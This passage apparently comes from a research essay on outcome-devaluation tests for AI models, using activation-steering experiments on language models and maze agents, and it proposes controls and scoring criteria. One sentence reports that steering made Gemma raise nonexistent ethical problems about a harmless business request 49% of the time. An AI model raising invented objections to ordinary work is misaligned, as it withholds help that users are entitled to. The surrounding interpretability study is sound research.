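Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The correlations replicated well. The "hostile" vector, for example, correlated with the ratings at −0.71. But only 3 of the 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction when used for steering, and the effect of steering correlated with the earlier measurements at −0.96. Steering with "content" lowered ratings by 4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. A loss of 4.6 points lowers a win rate of 50% to 49.3%.

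Hong attributes the reversed sign to the unsafe and otherwise unappealing activities in the steered half, saying that positive steering made Llama reject them so strongly that the average rating fell. The vector for "grateful" raised ratings by 0.5 points in an earlier version with fewer kinds of activity but lowered them by 4.5 in the full version.

The tiny size of the effect is harder to explain. Hong notes that Llama's preferences are weaker, with ratings that span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. But dividing Claude's changes by 3.6 would still leave about 59 and −84 points. Weak preferences should also be easier to shift. Adding one unit of log-odds in favor of option A raises its probability by 0.07 if it already leads by 2 units, but by 0.21 if it leads by only 0.3.

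A more likely reason is that Hong steered only layer 21 of 32. Sofroniew and colleagues had steered several middle layers, and found that steering elsewhere had little effect on preferences even though the correlations were just as strong. Until someone repeats the Llama experiment across layers, it mainly shows that a vector can predict preferences well but be useless for changing them when applied at a given layer.

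### Worth or confidence?

A direction that seems to represent how good something is may instead represent the model's estimate of how well it is doing. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction in Qwen3-8B from scripted conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule. They compared activations just before and just after the words that satisfy the rule, using text from after the player has worked it out.

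This "value axis" tracks confidence. On competition maths problems, it was lower when the model corrected itself. Steering it upwards made the model correct itself less often and say more often that its answer would be right.

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer particular words. After training, activation along the value axis was highest on the preferred word in 36% of the model's own answers, up from 21%. It hardly changed for the same words in the user's prompt. Steering an option in the prompt along the value axis did not make the model choose it more often. Steering along a separate "boundary axis", built by comparing paragraphs written before and after the first approval, raised the selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%.

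Some of the preference vector's results could therefore reflect confidence rather than preference. A confidence signal could also have reversed in the test with a cruel character, because a cruel reply is on the right track for that character. It could also separate true statements from false ones, as the preference vector does. Confidence explains the steering results less well, because Gilg and colleagues steered tasks in the user's prompt, where the value axis had no effect. But the two experiments used different models, and a model might also prefer tasks it expects to do well.

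An edit that lowers the model's confidence that an action will produce the outcome, P(o | a), could be mistaken for one that lowers the outcome's value, v(o).

### Refusing the food and leaving the lever

In all these choice experiments, the model picks between options named in the prompt. When the experimenter lowers the representation of a task, the model stops picking it. This is like checking that the rat now refuses the food, which shows only that the devaluation worked. The evidence for goal-directed control is that the rat also presses the lever less. No one seems to have run the equivalent test on a language model's valuation of an outcome. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model made moves, but the wind was unavoidable, so no move could secure or prevent the outcome.

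The closest work so far is *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, by Berg and Kaiser (2026). They had models write six short passages about each of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without steering. The models then processed the same text again while the researchers added a vector for positive or negative states, but only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking the models where they would like to continue. The more positive the steering had been, the more the models favoured that zone. Since the text was identical in every condition, the difference had to come from stored activations.

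The effect was robust in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B, where the preference vector had worked so well. Berg and Kaiser also asked the models to repeat one of the passages word for word. Most still could after strong steering, which suggests that the edit changed the zone's appeal without erasing the model's information about it. Gemma's recall got worse as the steering grew stronger.

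This separates the devaluation from the test, as the rat experiment does. But the steered passages are about the zone itself, so the zone's name can take on their value directly. Choosing a lever requires the further step of linking the lever to its outcome and that outcome to its current value.

### An experiment with means and outcomes

The missing experiment would lower the valuation of an outcome and then offer a choice between two actions, without mentioning the outcomes again. It could run as follows:

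1. Choose two tasks that the intact model picks about equally often, such as writing a short poem and solving a number puzzle.
2. Train a copy of the model on short episodes in which pressing button K always brings the poem and pressing button M always brings the puzzle. Each episode shows only one button. Train a second copy with the buttons reversed.
3. In a new conversation, list the two tasks without mentioning the buttons, and subtract the preference vector from the poem's text only.
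4. Ask the model to press a button, and record the probabilities of K and M before it receives either task.
5. Start again and lower the puzzle instead.

The link between buttons and tasks should be stored in the model's weights, not in the prompt. If the training episodes stayed in the prompt, their descriptions of the poem would keep their original valuation. If the experimenter lowered that valuation too, later mentions of the buttons could pick up the low value directly, since each token takes in information from earlier ones. That would make the button itself unpleasant, like shocking the rat for pressing the lever.

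With ℓ(K) as the log-odds of pressing K rather than M, the result is

D = ℓ(K | puzzle lowered) − ℓ(K | poem lowered)

Suppose K brings the poem, and the model presses K with probability 0.75 when the experimenter has lowered the puzzle's valuation and 0.25 when the experimenter has lowered the poem's. Then D is about 2.2. In the copy with the buttons reversed, D should be about −2.2. A constant preference for K, or a general effect of steering, can't produce this reversal.

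Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, give a reason to prefer editing a model's internal representation over giving it a written instruction. A language model has read many descriptions of how people behave, so if a prompt says that it now hates poems, it could make the right choice by extrapolating from those descriptions. With an edit, nothing in the prompt indicates that the poem has become less attractive.

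A written instruction is still a useful preliminary test. If telling the model that it hates poems doesn't change which button it presses, the model probably can't combine the two pieces of information in this format, in which case the edit can't work either.

Several checks should accompany the main test, each in a separate run with the same edit:

| Check | Expected result if the edit lowers the poem's worth |
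|---|---|
| Choose directly between the poem and the puzzle | The model avoids the poem |
| Describe the poem task and say which button brings it | Answers are as accurate as before |
| Estimate how likely K is to bring the poem, and how well the model would write it | Estimates stay the same |
| Say that someone has swapped the two buttons, then ask for a press | The model switches to the other button |
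| Subtract random directions, or a descriptive one such as large versus small | Little or no change in the choice of button |

The estimates help separate worth from confidence, though they rely on the model's own reports. Swapping the buttons tests whether the low value is now attached to K itself. If it is, the model will keep avoiding K even when K no longer produces the poem.

The episodes in step 2 teach only what each button does. To look for habits, an experimenter could add reinforcement learning that rewards pressing K in one setting and M in another, then compare copies of the model after short and long training, as Adams compared rats. A copy that rejects the poem when offered it directly but keeps pressing the button that produces it would be acting like Adams's overtrained rats.

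Gemma-3-27B is the obvious model to try first, because the preference vector already controls its direct choices. Gemma's results with the zones were weak, so OLMo-2-32B, which showed a clear effect there, would be a sensible second.

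## Scoring the result: clean positive, partial effect or null

A network can stop pursuing an outcome after an edit because the outcome has lost its worth, or for several less interesting reasons. To count as a clean positive, a result should meet nine conditions:

1. The experimenter fixes the predictions before the test, including the layer, the strength of the edit, the measure and the smallest drop that would count. Someone who tries twenty combinations can otherwise report the luckiest. Turner's series of posts on the maze network, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* by TurnTrout (2023), opens with a post of predictions.
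2. The network pursues the edited outcome less, starting with its first choice after the edit. This is the devaluation effect itself.
3. It pursues another outcome as much as before, or more. A damaged network would tend to pursue everything less.
4. Editing the other outcome gives the reverse pattern. Suppose the mouse heads for the corner whenever its activations are unclear. Any confusing edit would then look like a devaluation of the cheese, and only an edit to the corner's representation would reveal the mistake.
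5. Control edits barely affect the choice, although they do affect the network in other ways. Berg and Kaiser checked this for control vectors such as indoor versus outdoor and large versus small. They asked the models about their surroundings instead of their preferred zone, and in most cases the vectors moved the answers as intended. If a vector passes this check but leaves preferences alone, its failure to change them is informative.
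6. The network stays competent. In Gemma-3-27B, the share of responses that an automated judge passed as coherent fell to about 90% at a strength of 0.10, and Gilg and colleagues limited their main results to 0.06.
7. The network still registers the outcome. Otherwise the edit may have hidden it.
8. The shift holds in new layouts and along whole routes. Otherwise the edit may have suppressed a place or changed a single move.
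9. The edit keeps activations within their normal range. Later layers never learned to handle values outside it, so their response may be an accident of the weights.

In language models too, an edit meant to devalue an outcome can instead suppress a position, because each option has a position in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues copied activations from the end of one prompt into another that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed about 84% of choices in one set of tests. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the copied activations still reversed about 31% of choices. Part of the copied information therefore specified a position, regardless of which task was there.

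If the network pursues the edited outcome less but other conditions fail or remain untested, the result is a partial effect. The experimenter should report a null only if the whole confidence interval lies below the smallest drop that would have counted as an effect. An interval that includes both zero and a large drop is inconclusive.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent moves through mazes that contain an apple and a pear. The experimenter chooses 200 forks, each in a different maze, where the left branch leads to the apple and the right branch to the pear. The agent can also turn back or stand still. It faces the same forks under every edit. The control edit is the same size as the others but has a random direction.

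| Edit | Apple | Pear | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 (55%) | 80 (40%) | 10 (5%) |
| Apple edit | 30 (15%) | 158 (79%) | 12 (6%) |
| Pear edit | 164 (82%) | 24 (12%) | 12 (6%) |
| Control edit | 106 (53%) | 82 (41%) | 12 (6%) |

The comparison that matters is between the apple edit and the control edit, because both disturb the network by the same amount. With a and p as the shares of apple and pear choices, the selective effect of the apple edit is

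E = ½ [(a_control − a_edit) − (p_control − p_edit)]

= ½ [(0.53 − 0.15) − (0.41 − 0.79)] = 0.38

An edit that lowered both rates equally would score zero. With the factor of ½, E equals the drop in apple choices if every lost apple choice becomes a pear choice. The same calculation for the pear edit gives 0.29, so each edit shifts the agent's choices away from the outcome that edit targets.

To find the uncertainty, the experimenter scores the change at each fork. A switch from apple to pear scores 1. A switch from apple to neither, or from neither to pear, scores ½. Switches in the opposite direction get the same scores with a minus sign.

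| Score | 1 | ½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forks | 74 | 9 | 113 | 3 | 1 |

The 200 scores add up to 76, so their average is 0.38. Their standard deviation is about 0.50, so the standard error is 0.50/√200, or 0.035. The 95% confidence interval is 0.38 ± 0.07, or 31 to 45 percentage points.

That calculation treats the forks as independent. If they came from 20 mazes, with ten forks in each and a correlation of 0.5 between forks in the same maze, the standard error would be 2.3 times as large and the interval would run from 22 to 54 points. Resampling whole mazes accounts for this correlation, much as Berg and Kaiser resampled whole conversations.

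A single control edit is also too few, since Bush and colleagues found that random vectors varied enormously in their effects. With twenty random edits, the experimenter can check whether the apple edit has a larger selective effect than all of them. If it were no different from a random edit, it would have the largest effect only one time in 21.

The example doesn't yet show whether the agent still registers the apple or whether the edit works when the apple moves, so the experimenter runs two more tests with the apple edit in place. In one, the agent has to use the apple as a landmark to find a hidden reward on one of two sides. In the other, the apple and pear swap branches. If any one figure in the table below were different, the conclusion would change, even with the original apple rate still at 15%.

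| Figure under the apple edit | Clean result | Changed figure | What the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side chosen, with the apple as landmark | 92% | 50% | The edit hides the apple |
| Pear choices at the original forks | 79% | 30% | The edit causes general damage |
| Apple choices after the swap | 16% | 81% | The edit suppresses the left branch |

With general damage, 55% of choices lead to neither fruit, but the selective effect is still 13.5 points because apple choices fell more than pear choices. Competence therefore has to be checked separately, even when the selective effect is above zero.

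If the edit suppresses the left branch, the original 200 forks don't show it, because the apple was on the left in all of them. After the swap, the edit drives the agent away from the pear, which is why it chooses the apple so often.

### Scoring four experiments

The table scores the main edit in each of four experiments from earlier sections. "Partly" for predictions means the experimenters had some definite expectations before the result but no complete plan for the test.

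| Condition | Maze: cheese vector | Key collector: zeroed arms | Gemma: preference vector | Claude: emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions fixed beforehand | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Edited outcome falls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other outcome stays or rises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the other outcome gives the reverse | No | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |
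| Control edits do little | Partly | Not tested | Yes | Partly |
| Competence survives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Outcome still registered | No | Not tested | Not tested | Only with a weaker edit |
| Holds in new layouts and routes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Edit within normal range | Mostly | Partly | Probably | Doubtful |

None of the four is a clean positive for devaluation. The maze result is strong evidence that the mouse's choice depends on information about the cheese, but the edit probably works by hiding the cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector did not devalue the corner.

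The key collector gave a convincing result, but about places in the maze, not objects.

Gemma comes closest, although the tasks were options in a prompt, so the model had no route to plan. It is also unclear whether the model still represents a task accurately after the edit lowers the value it places on that task. When Gilg and colleagues steered negatively on one harmless passage in a long business request, the model raised nonexistent ethical problems 49% of the time. When they steered on a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt instead, it did so 2% of the time. The edit therefore acts on particular text, but it may change how the model interprets that text as well as how much the model favours it.

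For Claude, the main uncertainty is that the preference experiment used a strength at which the model's descriptions of the activities lost their content.

### What a partial effect can mean

A moderate average drop can come from a small change in every choice or a large change in some of them. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* (Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues) describes a 2021 experiment in which about a third of participants worked less for a devalued food, while the rest worked about equally for the devalued and valued foods. The group average still differed significantly between the two foods, so on the usual interpretation the whole group would have counted as goal-directed.

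In a network, the experimenter can check which choices change first as the edit gets stronger. If the edit lowers the apple's worth, it should reverse weak preferences before strong ones. Suppose the apple leads the pear by 1 unit of log-odds at some forks and by 3 units at others. An edit that takes away 2 units should reverse only the weak preferences, and one that takes away 4 should reverse both. If strong preferences change while weak ones survive, something else, such as the layout of the maze, probably determines where the edit works.

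### Why a null doesn't establish a habit

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, object that inferring a habit from a null result treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. A rat might also keep pressing a lever for a devalued food because it was confused or forgetful, or because it couldn't connect what it knew about the lever with what it wanted.

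Watson and colleagues add that animal studies often use too few subjects to detect an effect. A long test can also bias the result. Because no food arrives, rats gradually stop pressing for either food, so the difference in pressing shrinks. An experimenter who counts moves long after an edit could have the same problem, for instance if the agent ends up in the same dead end with or without the edit.

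Research on people gives another reason for caution. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and checked whether the students still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Longer practice did not produce stronger habits.

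This result was also null. The researchers suggest that such tests may not be sensitive to how much people have practiced, and that when people with compulsive disorders fail a devaluation test, the cause may be weak goal-directed control rather than strong habits.

A null result in a network has at least five possible explanations. One is that the choice is a habit, which is more plausible if the network rejects the outcome when offered it directly.

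The network may also have redundant copies of the information. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's recorded activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the new probe predicted preferences almost as well on similar tasks but much worse on unfamiliar topics. The new probe's direction also tracked the preferences of other personas nearly as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. This redundancy may be why deleting the original direction barely affected Gemma's choices.

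Mini and colleagues also found redundant cheese channels in the maze network. The remedy is to edit the copies together and compare the result with edits to the same number of random channels or directions.

Later layers can hide an effect by compensating for the edit, even without an active copy. Suppose an early layer adds 4 to the log-odds of the apple move, and a later layer adds 3 only when the early contribution is missing. An edit that removes the early contribution then lowers the probability of the move only from 0.98 to 0.95. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of self-repair in language models, where one layer makes up for the loss of another.

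To test for compensation, the experimenter can repeat the edit while holding the later layer's contribution at its value from the unedited run. In the example, the log-odds then fall to 0 and the probability to 0.50. If the cause were a redundant copy that was already active before the edit, holding its contribution fixed would make no difference.

An edit in the wrong layer can have no effect on the decision. In Gemma, copying activations at the end of the prompt reversed almost no choices at layer 35 or later. Probes could still predict the model's preferences there, but the model had apparently finished using that information. An edit at layer 40 could therefore give a null result even if the vector is good.

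Similar limits may apply to the key-collecting agent. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that probe accuracy for the current target fell from 97.6% in the last convolutional layer to 76.8% two layers later, while accuracy for the direction of the next move rose from 51.7% to 67.3%. This suggests that late edits would change the agent's movements more than its choice of target, although probe accuracy is only a rough guide.

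Finally, the edit may be too weak for some inputs. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues scaled each edit to raise a probe's output to a chosen level. For devaluation, the experimenter could lower the output to the level it has when the outcome is worthless, while checking that the activations stay within their normal range.

### Positive controls

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a null result that illustrates the problem. The agent, a network with about 5 million parameters, played Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Probes accurately predicted the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes on the raw game observations did just as well. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. The author concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

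Equal accuracy shows only that the information was already available in the input, as the cheese's position is in a picture of the maze. The steering may have failed because the vectors tracked information that the agent didn't use to make its choices.

A second experiment helps narrow down why steering failed. The author trained copies of the agent on new objectives, such as killing cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to perform as well as the retrained copies. The agent could therefore pursue these objectives and the measure could detect the change, so steering failed for some other reason.

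Several positive controls would make a null in a devaluation test more informative:

- Remove the outcome from the input. If the choice stays the same, it doesn't depend on the outcome's presence, and weakening the outcome's representation is unlikely to change it.
- Replace the whole layer with activations from an input without the outcome. If no information bypasses the layer, this must have the same effect as removing the outcome. If it doesn't, the editing code is probably faulty.
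- Lower the outcome's worth in another way, such as an instruction to a language model. If the instruction changes the choice but the edit doesn't, the edit is the likely problem.
- Offer the outcome directly while the edit is active. If the network still accepts it as readily as before, the devaluation has failed, and its other choices say nothing about habit.
- Run the full procedure on two networks trained for the purpose. One learns to choose according to outcome values that change from maze to maze, and the other learns to repeat fixed moves. The test should give a positive for one and a null for the other.

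The foot-pedal experiment included comparable checks. Afterwards, the students rated how confident they had been that the signal for the disconnected electrode no longer meant a shock, and identified which signal had predicted a shock to which wrist. These answers help to distinguish students who pressed out of habit from those who hadn't understood that the danger was gone.

### Separating ends from means

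A network may pursue a key because it opens the way to a gem, or it may have come to pursue keys for their own sake. An experimenter can tell which by devaluing the gem and the key separately and comparing the results.

The test needs levels where the gem is behind a lock and levels where an open path leads to it. Both should also contain a coin, so that the agent has something else to pursue. The value of fetching the key in a locked level is

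V(key) = k + P · g

Here k is the key's value in itself, P is the probability that fetching it leads to the gem, and g is the gem's value. Suppose P is 0.9, g is 10 and the coin is worth 4. If the key is only a means, k is 0 and fetching it is worth 9. Devaluing the gem to 1 lowers that to 0.9, so the agent should take the coin. If the key is also an end, with k equal to 6, fetching it is still worth 6.9 after the devaluation, so the agent should keep collecting keys.

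Lowering the value of the key itself should not affect whether the agent pursues the gem when the path is open. In a locked level, it may make the agent less likely to pursue the gem, because the agent must first collect the devalued key.

| Edit | Fetches the key when the gem is locked | Takes the open path to the gem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Gem devalued, key only a means | No | No |
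| Gem devalued, key also an end | Yes | No |
| Key devalued | Perhaps less often | Yes |

If devaluing the key also stops the agent from taking the open path, the edit has probably changed something the key and the gem share. This is a serious possibility in the key-collecting agent, because the same channels in its later layers respond to all four objects.

If the agent keeps fetching keys after the gem loses its value, it may value keys for their own sake, or it may fetch them out of habit. Devaluing the key helps separate these explanations, since an agent that values keys for their own sake should then stop. It's also possible that the gem's new value hasn't affected the earlier step, as with the rats that reduced the first of two actions only after tasting the devalued sugar again.

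The existing agent's behavior in a related test hints at how devaluation might turn out. Watson and colleagues describe contingency degradation, a companion to devaluation in which the experimenter breaks the link between an action and its outcome. Leaving the locks out of the four-armed maze did much the same, yet the agent still nearly always took the blue key first.

Key collection in that maze evidently didn't depend on the keys being useful. But the agent's training had always required it to collect the keys in order, and it may not have registered that the missing locks made them useless. No one appears to have tested this agent by devaluing the gem. The three gem detectors in its first layer would be a natural place to start, although weakening them might only hide the gem from the agent, not devalue it.

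### What a positive result licenses

A clean positive would support the claim that, in the situations tested, the network's choice of action depends on an internal representation that works like the outcome's current worth. Behaviour alone can't establish this. Williams borrows Sripada's distinction between a scale of value that only summarises an agent's choices and one that produces them. An observer can always construct a scale of the first kind if the choices are consistent enough, whatever mechanism produces them. An edit can show that a scale inside the network affects its choices.

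Williams considers the steering of Gemma the strongest evidence so far for something like a scale that produces choices. But because deleting the direction made almost no difference, Williams concludes that Gilg and colleagues have found at most part of the mechanism.

A positive result doesn't show that the outcome is a final goal, one the network pursues for its own sake. Someone who works fewer hours after a pay cut was working for money, but may have wanted the money for rent. Similarly, lowering the represented worth of a key could reduce key collection even if the key mattered only as a means of getting the gem.

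It also doesn't show that the network has a single, unified set of goals. The maze mouse was drawn to both the cheese and the corner, and the layout affected which one it pursued. In Gemma, the effect of an edit can depend on the persona. Steering upwards along the preference vector raised a judge's rating of the cruel character's evilness from 3.14 to about 4.9, but the ordinary assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

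The goal may not be stable either. The key-collecting agent's gating pattern persisted through training, but the roles of individual channels drifted. In Craftax, changing a small fraction of the agent's weights was enough to give it a new objective. A positive result applies only to the weights the experimenter tested, because further training could change both the goal and the activations that represent it.
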